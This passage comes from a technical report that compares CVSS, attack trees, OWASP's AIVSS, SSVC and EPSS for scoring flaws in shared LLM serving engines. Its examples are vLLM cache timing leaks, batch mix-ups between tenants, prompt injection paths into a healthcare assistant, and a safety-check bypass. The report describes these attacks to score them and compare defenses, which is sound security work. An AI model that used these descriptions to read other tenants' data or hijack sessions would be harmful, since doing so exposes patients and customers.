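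FIRST's definitions support counting the clinic's data as part of the vulnerable system. The specification defines a system by its coherent function and set of security policies, and its confidentiality metric covers the information that the system manages. The serving engine manages the prompts and answers in its own memory, whoever sent them. As in v3.1, an engine and the only gateway it serves count as one system.

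The clinic's summarizing tool could also be read as a subsequent system, which FIRST's glossary defines as one whose security policy the attack violates but which doesn't contain the flaw. The tool has its own function and policy, and the leak violates that policy. FIRST also treats something that a consumer would regard as a product as a system, so the clinic could regard its tool as one. But the objection from v3.1 still applies, because the attacker reads only the engine's copy.

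The User Guide gives eleven examples of where one system ends and another begins, and none involves two customers of one program. The closest passage concerns horizontal privilege escalation, in which one user gains the access of another with equal rights. FIRST writes that the attacker usually gains no new capabilities, so the added harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is None, but then counts a loss of integrity because the attacker can impersonate someone. Taken literally, this guidance means that reading another tenant's answer is not a loss of confidentiality. That contradicts the specification, which defines confidentiality as limiting disclosure to authorized users.

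FIRST's guidance therefore supports counting harm to other tenants of a shared engine as impact on the vulnerable system, though it doesn't say so directly. When tenants run in separate containers or virtual machines, harm to another tenant is clearly subsequent system impact. Scorers also struggle with simpler cases. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a post on the XWiki wiki software forum, the writer can't see how cross-site scripting harms the browser, since browsers already keep websites apart. FIRST uses cross-site scripting as a standard example of subsequent system impact.

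### An account that anyone can open

Privileges Required affects these scores much more than the choice of system does. If an attacker needs no privileges, the timing leak moves to set 012201 and its score rises from 2.3 to 6.3. In v3.1, the same change raises the score from 3.1 to 3.7. The v4.0 increase is so large because only a network attack that needs neither privileges nor interaction reaches level 0 in group 1.

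OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) is a published example with the same set of metric values. This vLLM flaw lets an attacker bypass a safety check by sending several parts of a prompt at once. It scores 6.3, with AT:P for the race condition, no privileges or user interaction required, and a Low loss of availability.

FIRST's rule for deciding whether a hosted service requires privileges is awkward. It says that self-service accounts generally don't count as a requirement if attackers can grant themselves privileges as part of the attack, but that how an attacker obtains credentials beforehand, for example through a free trial, is outside the metric. None is the more natural reading for a service where anyone can sign up in a minute, and Low is right for one that opens accounts only under contract. A yes-or-no leak on the open service would then score 6.3 and a copied answer on the closed one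 6.0, an order that is hard to justify. The batch mix-up on the open service would score 8.2 (High), or 6.9 (Medium) if the clinic is treated as a subsequent system.

### Does v4.0 suit shared services better?

Version 4.0 describes these flaws better than v3.1, but its scores are not clearly better. The vector can now show that an attack depends on load or timing, and it can distinguish a victim who only uses the service from one whose request picks up something the attacker planted. When tenants have separate systems, it can also record how severe the impact was on each side.

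The environmental metrics in v4.0 distinguish the timing leak from the hash collision much better than v3.1, where both scored 2.6. In v4.0, an organization can mark a threat to human safety, but only for flaws that affect integrity or availability, which excludes the timing leak. With AT:P, PR:L, UI:P and VI:L, the hash collision has a base score of 2.1. If a clinic can predict that an altered summary could cause a major injury, it can set Modified Subsequent System Integrity to Safety, which raises the score to 6.6.

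The Confidentiality Requirement works less well. Its default is already the worst case, so a clinic with sensitive records can't use it to raise a score. The requirement covers only the vulnerable system, so setting it to Low lowers the batch mix-up's score from 6.0 to 4.8 if the data is in that system, but has no effect if the data is in a subsequent one. It never affects the timing leak's score, because the leak's confidentiality loss is Low. In v3.1, the same metric could raise the timing leak's score to 3.4.

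A CVSS v4.0 score can still reflect only one load condition at a time. An operator whose server is quiet every night can set Modified Attack Requirements to None, which raises the timing leak's score from 2.3 to 5.3.

FIRST put two other relevant properties into supplemental metrics, which are optional and never change the score:

- Automatable records whether an attacker can reliably automate every step of an attack across multiple targets, from finding them to exploiting them. For the timing leak, the answer could be Yes if many tenants use one known template and the server is quiet, and No if someone must work out a new template for each victim. The metric does not count the requests an attack needs.
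- Value Density records how much an attacker gains from one successful attack, as Diffuse or Concentrated. FIRST lists cloud service providers as Concentrated, which suits a server full of customers' prompts. But a single timing test yields one yes or no, which suits Diffuse. Neither value gives the number of tenants.

Neither published vector for the timing leak uses these two metrics. Cybersecurity Help sets another supplemental metric, Provider Urgency, to Clear, meaning no urgency.

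Like v3.1, FIRST's CVSS v4.0 has no metric for a boundary between tenants inside one engine, the number of affected customers, or accidental harm. These remaining gaps are the ones most specific to shared services. The mix-up requires a large batch, so Attack Requirements (AT) is Present, which lowers the score from 7.1 to 6.0 even for a provider whose ordinary workload produces such batches every day.

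## Attack trees that combine CVSS scores along a path

CVSS rates one flaw at a time, but an attacker may have to exploit several weaknesses in a row to reach a target such as a patient's record. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi draw attack trees for a healthcare assistant, give each step CVSS v3.1 values and calculate a single score for each path.

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and the steps toward it at its leaves. Nagaraja and Bahsi use attack-defense trees, which also show where countermeasures could go. The attacker's three goals in these trees are to interfere with medical procedures, leak electronic health records and block access to them. The trees come from their companion study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), which rated risks by likelihood times impact and considered the specialist knowledge an attack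 requires. The CVSS version omits that factor, but anyone can check its inputs against public records.

### From single steps to a path

Each path has two stages. A precondition, such as a stolen login, gives the attacker a foothold, and an execution step uses it. For every step, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a CVE record with a similar technique and attacker, and copy its values for Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and User Interaction. If several records fit, they use the one easiest to exploit. If none fits, they adapt the values of the closest analogy.

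FIRST's formula turns these values into an exploitability score, E, for each step. The tree then combines the steps:

```
OR  (any one step is enough):    E = highest E among the steps
AND (every step is necessary):   E = lowest E among the steps
Precondition P, then step V:     E = min( E(P), E(V*) )
```

V* is the execution step V with a new value for Attack Complexity and the other three values unchanged. The new value is Low if more of the preconditions are Low than High, and High otherwise, including in a tie. The idea is that a stable foothold makes the next step easier and a fragile one makes it harder.

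Impact is scored only at the root, because the same stolen login can serve several goals and adding impact at each step would count the harm more than once. Each goal has a High impact on one property and none on the other two, which gives an impact subscore of 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60.

### The path to a leaked health record

One branch of the health-record tree covers compromised model sessions. It includes two cache leaks, one in which a shared cache returns another user's answer and one modeled on PromptPeek. Any of three preconditions opens the branch:

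| Precondition | CVE record used | E | Attack Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak authentication | CVE-2025-46801 | 3.89 | Low |
| No isolation between sessions | CVE-2025-32441 | 1.62 | High |
| Session data not cleared | CVE-2023-4969 | 1.83 | Low |

The last record is LeftoverLocals, which Nagaraja and Bahsi use for the same precondition in their tree for medical procedures. FIRST's formula gives it an E of 1.83 with Scope Unchanged. The execution steps include session hijacking and session fixation, in which the attacker gets a victim to use a session the attacker already knows. Both steps have an E of 3.89. The cache leaks are alternatives to them.

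```
E(P)    = max(3.89, 1.62, 1.83)   = 3.89
AC      = majority of L, H, L     = Low
E(V*)   = 3.89
E(path) = min(3.89, 3.89)         = 3.89
Score   = Roundup(3.89 + 3.60)    = 7.5
```

The vLLM timing leak, a real cache leak, scored 2.6. Of the 4.9 points between the two scores, about 2.7 come from exploitability and 2.2 from impact. The difference in impact is reasonable because the tree's goal is to disclose a health record, while the timing leak only confirms a guess.

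The difference in exploitability has little to do with caches. Weak authentication and session hijacking both reach the v3.1 formula's maximum exploitability value of 3.89. Since an OR takes the highest value, the branch would score 7.5 however hard the cache leaks were to exploit. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* also gives 7.5 to a flaw that lets anyone obtain a web server's administrator password with one simple request.

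A path that goes only through the cache scores lower. Nagaraja and Bahsi write that the PromptPeek-style leak requires a lack of isolation between sessions and a lack of query filtering, and neither of these is weak authentication. If missing isolation is the only precondition, E(P) is 1.62, so the path can score at most 5.3. Using the timing leak's published values for the execution step lowers E to 1.18 and the score to 4.8. Both scores fit the cache route better than 7.5 does.

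### Why so many paths score 7.5

The paper's tables list 15 branches across the three goals, and 13 of them score 7.5. The exceptions are interception of a web session, at 5.9, and prompt flooding, at 6.5.

Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering to their modeling choices. They look at services that attackers can reach over a network, usually with little difficulty and without an account or a user's help. They also assume that no defenses are in place and give each goal one High impact. With Scope Unchanged, the maximum score for harm to a single property is 7.5, and these branches all reach it. The rules contribute to this because a single leaf with an E of 3.89 raises a whole OR group to the maximum.

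They respond that the tree keeps information that is missing from the score. For example, prompt injection and errors in the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks both score 7.5, but the first calls for better protection of users' devices and prompts, and the second for integrity checks between components. They see the scores mainly as a way to compare paths and recommend looking at how much a defense changes E.

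In their analysis of prompt injection, for example, the attacker can gain control of the prompt channel in five ways, the easiest of which is to take over a user's machine.

| Defense | E of the path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Tie sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Harden all five and have a person approve high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 |

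Tying sessions to devices cuts the exploitability score (E) of a machine takeover from 3.89 to 1.62, but the attacker can still use a stolen login, which scores 2.84. Once all five ways in are harder, requiring human approval doesn't lower the path's score, because it doesn't address the easiest remaining route. Nagaraja and Bahsi, who put human approval in the highest of four cost levels, still value it as a safeguard.

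This works well for an engineer choosing among defenses for one system, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a cache leak deserves attention before a hijacked session, because both have the same score until somebody models the defenses.

### What a borrowed CVE record leaves behind

Nagaraja and Bahsi use CVE-2025-32441 for missing session isolation. NVD's *CVE-2025-32441* (2025) places the flaw in the session code of Rack, a library for Ruby web applications, and labels it as a race condition and improper session expiration. GitLab scores it 4.2, for a network attack of High complexity that needs an ordinary account but no user interaction. Scope is Unchanged, and the harm to confidentiality and integrity is Low.

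The Rack flaw has an exploitability (E) of 1.62, the same as the vLLM timing leak when scored without user interaction, but the attacks are different. In Rack, the attacker has to win a race between web requests, whereas in vLLM they have to distinguish a small time difference from the effects of other traffic. Unrelated flaws often have the same E because network attacks have only 12 possible combinations of the other three exploitability values.

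LeftoverLocals is a worse match for uncleared session data. Both involve old data, but LeftoverLocals requires running a program on the victim's GPU, while someone who inherits an old chat session needs only the assistant's web page. Nagaraja and Bahsi say the records they chose reflect a comparable attacker position, but the LeftoverLocals record does not. If the attack works over the network with an ordinary account, E should be 2.84 instead of 1.83. The published score stays the same despite this error only because weak authentication already sets the maximum.

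A borrowed value also stays the same when the software changes. Addagada reports that vLLM 0.26.0 rejects a block size of one token, the setting that would let an attacker guess a prompt one token at a time. Addagada therefore puts the practical success rate of that attack at zero on current vLLM, but notes that older variants and LMCache, a separate caching system, still allow different block sizes. A provider could use the tree for either setup but would have to choose new values for the cache step each time.

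### How the rules treat cross-tenant flaws

The majority rule causes a larger problem because it replaces the Attack Complexity of the execution step, which is often the difficult step in cross-tenant flaws. In the table, each of the four vLLM flaws is the only execution step in the paper's session branches, and the three preconditions are unchanged. The hash collision is under the goal of interfering with medical procedures, and the other three flaws are under leaked records. The leftover-memory flaw again has GitLab's v3.1 vector.

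| Flaw | Published E | E in the tree | Published score | Score in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing leak | 1.18 | 2.07 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Hash collision | 1.18 | 2.07 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Batch mix-up | 1.62 | 2.84 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Leftover memory | 2.84 | 2.84 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

The batch mix-up shows the effect most clearly. Its confidentiality rating is High in both calculations, so its score rises by 1.2 points only because the tree changes Attack Complexity to Low. The flaw still needs a batch of about 150,000 tokens, which weak authentication does not help produce.

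The same rule can lower a score when the attacker gains an option. Suppose weak authentication is the only precondition and the execution step has an E of 3.89, so the path scores 7.5. If somebody then discovers a second way in, with High complexity, the vote is tied, the execution step's complexity becomes High, and its E falls to 2.22. The score drops to 5.9, although the attacker can still use the easy way in. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, but it makes attacks look harder than they may be.

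An analyst could fix both problems fairly easily by scoring each precondition together with the execution step, using the higher Attack Complexity of the two, and then taking the easiest pair. The batch mix-up would keep its High rating, and adding another way in could never lower the score.

The minimum rule is easier to defend, though it departs from FIRST's advice on chains of vulnerabilities. In FIRST's example, a remote flaw lets an attacker run code on a machine if a user takes part, and a local flaw then has High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST uses the remote flaw's exploitability and scores the chain 8.8, because the remote flaw gives the attacker the local access that the second flaw requires. The minimum rule would use the local flaw's lower exploitability and give 7.8, lowering the score for an access requirement the attacker has already met.

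For a cache attack, FIRST's approach could err in the other direction by dropping the difficulty of reading the timing signal. That difficulty should stay in the score because opening an account doesn't reduce the timing noise on a busy server. The minimum rule keeps it but ignores how obstacles add up, and a cache attack has several. If two independent steps each succeed half the time, both succeed only a quarter of the time, but the rule gives a path with two equally hard steps the same E as a path with one. This matters because Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to approximate likelihood.

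### A tree for one organization

Nagaraja and Bahsi fix Scope as Unchanged in every calculation because, they say, all three goals lie within the healthcare assistant's own security domain. They exclude effects that spread to other systems. This agrees with FIRST's definition for tenants that share a serving engine. For tenants in separate virtual machines, Scope should be Changed, and the highest score for a confidentiality-only path would rise from 7.5 to 8.6. The method also discards the Changed value in the published vector for LeftoverLocals.

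Even with the right Scope, the trees would not show who else uses the hardware. Suppose the clinic runs the assistant on a hosted model and the law firm is another customer of the same provider. The tree has a leaf for a malicious user, but that user is authorized to use the assistant, and the law firm has no account on it. A path that starts outside the clinic's system needs a new leaf, such as "attacker and victim share a cache", combined by AND with the steps for reading the cache.

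The method would allow such a leaf, and the tree could then show the tenant boundary that the CVSS vector cannot. Scoring a defense at that leaf would still be awkward. Nagaraja and Bahsi generally represent stronger isolation by raising Attack Complexity from Low to High, but their record for missing isolation already sets it to High. E would therefore stay at 1.62 even if the provider gave every tenant a secret salt and completely stopped the cache attack.

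Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that they had to use proxies for multi-tenant inference artifacts in CVSS v3.1, which "compresses distinct LLM attack families into similar exploitability values". They propose rescoring the same trees with full CVSS v4.0 vectors to see how the path rankings and recommended defenses change. They expect v4.0 to suit multi-tenant services better because it describes attack requirements and the environment in more detail.

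But v4.0 can't record a tenant boundary inside one engine either, and it has no exploitability sub-score for the tree to combine. FIRST had warned in the v3.1 guide that later versions might change or remove the sub-scores, so extensions should not rely on their absolute values. Nagaraja and Bahsi could instead build one v4.0 vector for each complete path and score it once, but they would need a new rule for combining each metric's values across the steps of the path.

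## OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, calls its method the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS starts from a finished CVSS v4.0 score and raises it according to what the affected AI system can do on its own, whereas Nagaraja and Bahsi build their path scores from individual CVSS metrics.

### Versions, developers and purpose

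TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) lists version 0.5 as a draft from July 30, 2025. In November 2025, AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that OWASP expected to finish version 1.0 in 2026. The latest version, 0.8, came out on March 19, 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). OWASP says version 0.8 incorporates more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5, and it still invites changes.

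Ken Huang, Michael Bargury, Vineeth Sai Narajala, Bhavya Gupta and Tim Marple lead the project. They published version 0.8 with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and other OWASP projects. The review board includes staff from NIST, Anthropic and Stanford University.

AIVSS is meant for agentic AI, which OWASP describes as systems that pursue goals, make plans and act through external tools, using memory and context. A hosted model that only returns text doesn't fit this description. But agents often run on hosted models, so a flaw in a shared serving engine can affect them too.

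### The early design

AIVSS began as a different formula that covered AI systems in general. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* gives it as follows:

```
Score       = (w1 × Base + w2 × AI-specific + w3 × Impact)
              × Temporal × Mitigation
Base        = min( 10, AV × AC × PR × UI × S × scope multiplier )
AI-specific = MR × DS × EI × DC × AD × AA × LL × GV × CS × model complexity
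Impact      = (C + I + A + SI) / 4
```

The base metrics and most of their weights come from CVSS v3.1, and an operator can modify them for one installation. Scope is 1 if Unchanged and 1.5 if Changed. C, I, A and SI are the impacts on confidentiality, integrity, availability and society, each from 0 to 1. The temporal factor reflects available attack code, fixes and confidence in the report. Mitigation runs from 1.0 for strong defenses to 1.5 for weak ones, and model complexity from 1.0 to 1.5. The nine AI-specific metrics run from 0 to 1, with higher values for worse problems:

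| Metric | What it rates |
|---|---|
| MR, Model Robustness | Weakness against manipulated inputs and declining accuracy |
| DS, Data Sensitivity | Poor protection of data, its integrity and its origin |
| EI, Ethical Implications | Bias, lack of transparency and harm to society |
| DC, Decision Criticality | Damage from wrong decisions |
| AD, Adaptability | Lack of monitoring, retraining and response to new threats |
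| AA, Adversarial Attack Surface | Exposure to theft of the model or its training data |
| LL, Lifecycle Vulnerabilities | Weak security from development to operation |
| GV, Governance and Validation | Lack of audits, oversight and compliance |
| CS, Cloud Security Alliance LLM Taxonomy | Nine threats to language models in the cloud |

The weights depend on the edition. In *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, Huang used 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30 in the second version of a calculator that had only the first five AI-specific metrics. The suggested weights in the OWASP edition with the cloud metric are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

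Neither edition can use the whole scale from 0 to 10. With every metric at its worst, the OWASP edition's base term is 0.71, its AI-specific term is 1.5 and its impact term is 1. The weighted sum is 1.16, and weak mitigation raises it to 1.7. Even if the undefined scope multiplier adds a second factor of 1.5, the maximum is 1.9, so every flaw rates Low. The formula also multiplies the AI-specific metrics together, so nine ratings of 0.7 give a product of 0.04, and a single 0 makes the whole term 0, however badly the system protects its data.

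OWASP's example is a system with minimally protected sensitive data and few defenses against attack. OWASP gives the system's score as 0.323, but the listed inputs produce about 0.23. The example also halves the weight for Attack Complexity to represent an easier attack. This lowers the score, although an easier attack should raise it.

### The current design

Version 0.8 drops this formula and treats an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier" for an ordinary software flaw. In OWASP's example, a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor.

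```
AARS  = (10 − CVSS_Base) × (Factor_Sum / 10) × ThM
AIVSS = (CVSS_Base + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor
```

CVSS_Base must be a CVSS v4.0 score, because OWASP considers the metrics of v3.1 too different. AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, fills part of the gap between that score and 10. Factor_Sum adds up ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
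| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad tools with high authority |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts drive actions and plans |
| Context | The agent ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | High variation with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | Fully traceable decisions | Nobody can trace why the agent acted |
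| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | The agent can switch roles or cross tenant boundaries |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | The agent can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes |

A rating of 0.5 means the ability is present but limited. ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. Mitigation_Factor is 1.00 for weak or no defenses, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. The final score uses the same severity ratings as CVSS.

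### Scoring the timing leak with and without an agent

The AIVSS calculation for the vLLM timing leak starts from 2.3, the score of the best-fitting CVSS v4.0 vector, because AIVSS does not accept the published v3.1 score of 2.6. The v4.0 vector should leave out Exploit Maturity, because the threat multiplier already covers it.

Suppose the clinic uses its summarizing tool on a shared vLLM server without salts. Later it replaces the tool with an agent that reads patients' messages, checks their records and books appointments without asking staff. The server, the cache and the other tenants stay the same.

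| Factor | Summarizing tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0: staff act on the summaries themselves | 1: it books appointments alone |
| Tools | 0: it has none | 0.5: it can change appointments, but only through approved functions |
| Language | 0.5: it uses plain language only to write summaries | 1: patients' messages lead directly to actions |
| Context | 0: it sees only the document | 1: it combines messages, records and the calendar |
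| Non-determinism | 0.5: the wording varies within a set format | 0.5: its choices vary within strict limits |
| Opacity | 0.5: logs show the text but not the reasoning | 0.5: the same |
| Persistence | 0: it starts afresh with each document | 1: it remembers patients between sessions |
| Identity | 0: it has one account | 0.5: each tool has its own permissions |
| Multi-agent | 0: it works alone | 0: it works alone |
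| Self-modification | 0: its configuration is fixed | 0: its configuration is fixed |
| Factor_Sum | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The threat multiplier is 0.97 because the vLLM advisory describes how to test for the leak. Without salts, nothing reliably stops the attack, so the mitigation factor is 1.

```
Summarizing tool:  AARS  = (10 − 2.3) × 0.15 × 0.97 = 1.12
                   AIVSS = (2.3 + 1.12) × 1         = 3.4  (Low)

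Agent:             AARS  = (10 − 2.3) × 0.60 × 0.97 = 4.48
                   AIVSS = (2.3 + 4.48) × 1         = 6.8  (Medium)
```

The 3.4-point increase comes entirely from the agent's abilities. Tenancy doesn't contribute, because the law firm can reach the same cache in both cases.

The timing leak does not let the law firm use the agent's tools or book an appointment. An agent could make the leak somewhat worse by putting more patient data into its prompts. But most of the added points come from abilities that don't help the attacker, such as acting without approval.

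The uplift makes more sense for the hash collision, which can change another tenant's answer. A person who reads a wrong summary may notice the mistake, but an agent may act on it. Yet AIVSS raises the two flaws' scores by almost the same amount. The table uses the default threat multiplier and no mitigation for all four vLLM flaws.

| Flaw | CVSS v4.0 | AIVSS, summarizing tool | AIVSS, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
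| Timing leak | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Hash collision | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Leftover memory | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Batch mix-up | 6.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 |

For this agent, the formula simplifies to 5.82 + 0.418 × CVSS_Base. The score therefore depends mostly on the agent. Even a bug with a CVSS score of 0 would get 5.8, and differences between flaws' CVSS scores shrink by more than half.

This can lead to the wrong fix. If the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or adding human oversight, rather than focusing on a patch. This makes sense when an attacker can steer the agent. For the timing leak, restricting the agent would lower the score but leave the cache just as exposed, whereas a secret salt for each tenant would stop the leak.

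### What AIVSS records about tenants

Three parts of version 0.8 mention or come close to the tenant boundary:

- OWASP's catalog of agent risks includes leftover memory that leaks data between tenants, and memory from one user's session that affects another user. The catalog helps an assessor recognize such flaws, but a flaw's category does not enter the formula.
- The Identity factor gives a rating of 1 to an agent that can "cross tenant boundaries dynamically". This describes an agent that changes its own access, not a leak in the engine underneath. If an assessor applied it to the timing leak anyway, the summarizing tool's score would rise from 3.4 to 4.2. An agent that switches roles within one company would get the same rating.
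- The Persistence factor concerns what the agent remembers. An assessor could count the prefix cache as short-lived memory and rate it 0.5, which would give the summarizing tool 3.8. But a cache on a private server would get the same rating.

No factor in the scoring system records whether tenants share an engine or how many of them a flaw exposes, and neither does the cloud metric in the early design. That metric's nine parts include disclosure of sensitive data and denial of service, but they don't distinguish a leak to another customer from any other leak.

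Isolation can affect the score only through the mitigation factor. If the provider gives every tenant a secret salt and checks that every cache uses it, the factor's strongest available value lowers the agent's score from 6.8 to 4.5. Moving the agent to a private server would have the same effect, since the agent's ten ratings wouldn't change. CVSS can give either setup an environmental score of 0.

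OWASP sets the minimum at 0.67 because, it argues, no defense can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behavior. That argument fits prompt injection, where an attacker may find new wording that gets past a filter, but not cache leaks between tenants, where a salt prevents one tenant's request from matching another's cache entry. An assessor can choose not to score a flaw that can no longer occur, but the formula doesn't provide for this.

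### Subjective ratings and untested weights

Small judgments can change the severity rating. If an assessor considers the agent's access to patient records and the calendar broad enough to rate Tools at 1 instead of 0.5, the score rises from 6.8 to 7.2, which is High.

A larger uncertainty is whether to rate everything the agent can do or only what matters for the flaw. The rubric covers the agent's abilities in general, but in several of OWASP's ten worked examples, a factor gets 0 because it plays no part in the scenario. For example, a logging failure gets 0 for Language because it is "a code defect". The timing leak is also a property of the code, and hardly any of the ten factors affect it. If all ten were 0, the agent's score would be 2.3 instead of 6.8.

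OWASP acknowledges that the scores depend on qualitative judgments and says organizations should use them as one input among many. It also advises comparing severity ratings and ignoring small decimal differences. That advice helps when the choice is between 9.4 and 9.7, but not when it is between Low and Medium.

Little evidence supports the weights. Each of the ten factors counts equally, so long-term memory adds as much as the power to act alone in a critical system. OWASP calls the 0.67 minimum a provisional value that it chose by consensus and plans to adjust with data from real use. It explains the default threat multiplier of 0.97 by arguing that attackers can quickly turn a published demonstration into an attack on an agent, but it cites no measurements for the number. OWASP also warns users not to average AIVSS scores because the distances between them have no fixed meaning, yet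 the formula averages ten ratings that have the same limitation.

In December 2025, OWASP asked people who had worked on its framework to rank its ten categories of agent risk. It describes the result as "an external validation signal", but the respondents were not very independent of the framework. The survey also did not test the factors or their weights. Respondents put manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, while OWASP's worked example for that category has the lowest of the ten scores, 7.1. The survey gives the formula little support, though one example can't represent a whole category.

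AIVSS needs a CVSS v4.0 score, which an assessor can calculate without a CVE record, as OWASP does for its invented examples. Spektion, a security company that sells monitoring of software behavior, therefore overstates the problem when it objects that AIVSS needs a published CVE to start from. The dependence on CVSS is still a weakness because disputes over CVSS scoring carry over to AIVSS. For example, setting Privileges Required to None gives the timing leak a starting CVSS score of 6.3 and doubles the summarizing tool's AIVSS score to 6.8.

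Spektion also considers AIVSS hard to adopt and its scores hard to keep current, since AI tools change so often. OWASP's instructions do call for detailed knowledge of the agent's design and a new assessment after any material change, such as a new tool or model. A provider can know which caches its tenants share but may not know what each tenant's agent is allowed to do. It would need that information from every tenant to score a single flaw in the shared engine, and would end up with a different score for each.

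## SSVC, EPSS and a test of four scoring systems

CVSS, the attack trees and AIVSS all produce a severity score between 0 and 10, and someone must then decide how to respond to the flaw. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a few questions whose answers lead to a decision. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

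### Decisions instead of scores

CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, released the first version of SSVC in 2019, a year after criticizing CVSS. The questions depend on who has to decide. A supplier planning a patch ends up with one of four answers: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. CISA (2022), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has its own version for government bodies and critical infrastructure:

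- Track: no action is necessary yet, and the normal update schedule is soon enough.
- Track*: the schedule is the same, but the flaw may need closer monitoring.
- Attend: supervisors should get involved, and the fix should come sooner than usual.
- Act: senior leaders should get involved too, and the fix should come as soon as possible.

Five values determine the decision. Exploitation is None, Public PoC (a public proof of concept) or Active. Automatable is Yes if an attacker can reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them. Technical Impact is Total if the attacker gains complete control of the software or access to all the information on the system, and Partial otherwise. The last two values are the software's importance to an organization's mission and the harm to the public, which CISA combines into a single rating of Low, Medium or High. The rating is High if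 an essential function depends on the software or if the harm would be irreversible, such as several deaths.

CISA adds the first three values to many CVE records. Those in the table come from the CVE Program's records of the batch mix-up and the hash collision, and from Exploit Intel's entry for the timing leak. The decisions follow from CISA's tree.

| Flaw | Exploitation | Automatable | Technical Impact | Decision |
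|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing leak | None | No | Partial | Track |
| Hash collision | None | No | Partial | Track |
| Batch mix-up | Public PoC | No | Partial | Track, or Track* if the combined rating is High |

CISA seems to have rated the batch mix-up Public PoC because of vLLM's own advisory, which it linked with the tag "exploit". The same value would suit the timing leak, because its advisory also describes a test and Zheng's group had published an attack on vLLM in 2024. The decision would still be Track or Track*.

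### What the values capture about other tenants

Automatable matters more, because rating the timing leak Yes would raise the decision for an essential service from Track to Attend. CISA suggests considering what would stop a flaw from spreading by itself between systems. A single effective barrier is enough for a rating of No, and a required login usually counts as one.

Leaks between tenants will usually get No for Automatable, because every tenant of a paid service has a login. This is right in that the timing attack can't spread from one provider to another. But once someone at the law firm knows the clinic's template, a script can test 10,000 patient names on one server without further help, and Automatable doesn't measure this repetition. CISA's guide also doesn't specify whether a login is an effective barrier when anyone can open an account in a minute.

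Technical Impact depends on how much of the affected component's information leaks, regardless of who owns it. A flaw that exposes everything on a server with two tenants is therefore Total, while one that exposes the prompts of one million of a service's two million tenants is Partial. The timing leak is also Partial because it reveals only a yes or no answer.

These two values can set a deadline. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* explains the rules in CISA's directive BOD 26-04 for government agencies. They also consider whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities and whether untrusted people can reach the system over a public network. For a flaw that is not on the list, in a system that they can reach, the deadlines are:

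| Automatable | Technical Impact | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | 60 days |
| Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Total | 14 days |
| Yes | Total | 3 days |

With CISA's values, all three vLLM flaws get a 60-day deadline for a fix, although the batch mix-up can show one user another user's answer and the timing leak only lets an attacker confirm a guess. An agency that buys access to a hosted model can't install the fix itself, so it would have to rely on the provider to do it.

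CISA's guide also distinguishes a fix, an official patch that removes the problem, from a workaround, often a configuration change. The optional salt for the timing leak is closer to a workaround, but the available remedy doesn't change the decision in CISA's tree.

### Exploitation that nobody observes

An EPSS result gives the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days and a percentile, which is the share of other flaws less likely to be exploited. GitHub (2024) describes an example flaw with a probability of 90.534 percent, at the 95th percentile. In mid-June 2026, Exploit Intel listed the vLLM timing leak at 0.24 percent, or about one in 400, and at the 15th percentile.

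Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS, announced version 5 for June 15 in *EPSS V5 Is Here* and calls it a 23 percent improvement. The 0.24 percent may therefore come from version 4 or version 5. Even a better model depends on evidence of attacks, and *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) measured that version's performance against collected exploitation activity, which covered about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month.

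Such evidence is hard to collect for a cache attack on a hosted service. Security products often detect exploitation by recognizing suspicious network traffic, but the law firm's guesses are ordinary prompts, sent over an encrypted connection with a valid key. The provider might notice thousands of nearly identical prompts in its logs, but outsiders would learn of this only if the provider told them. The batch mix-up can happen without an attacker, and EPSS does not estimate the chance of an accident.

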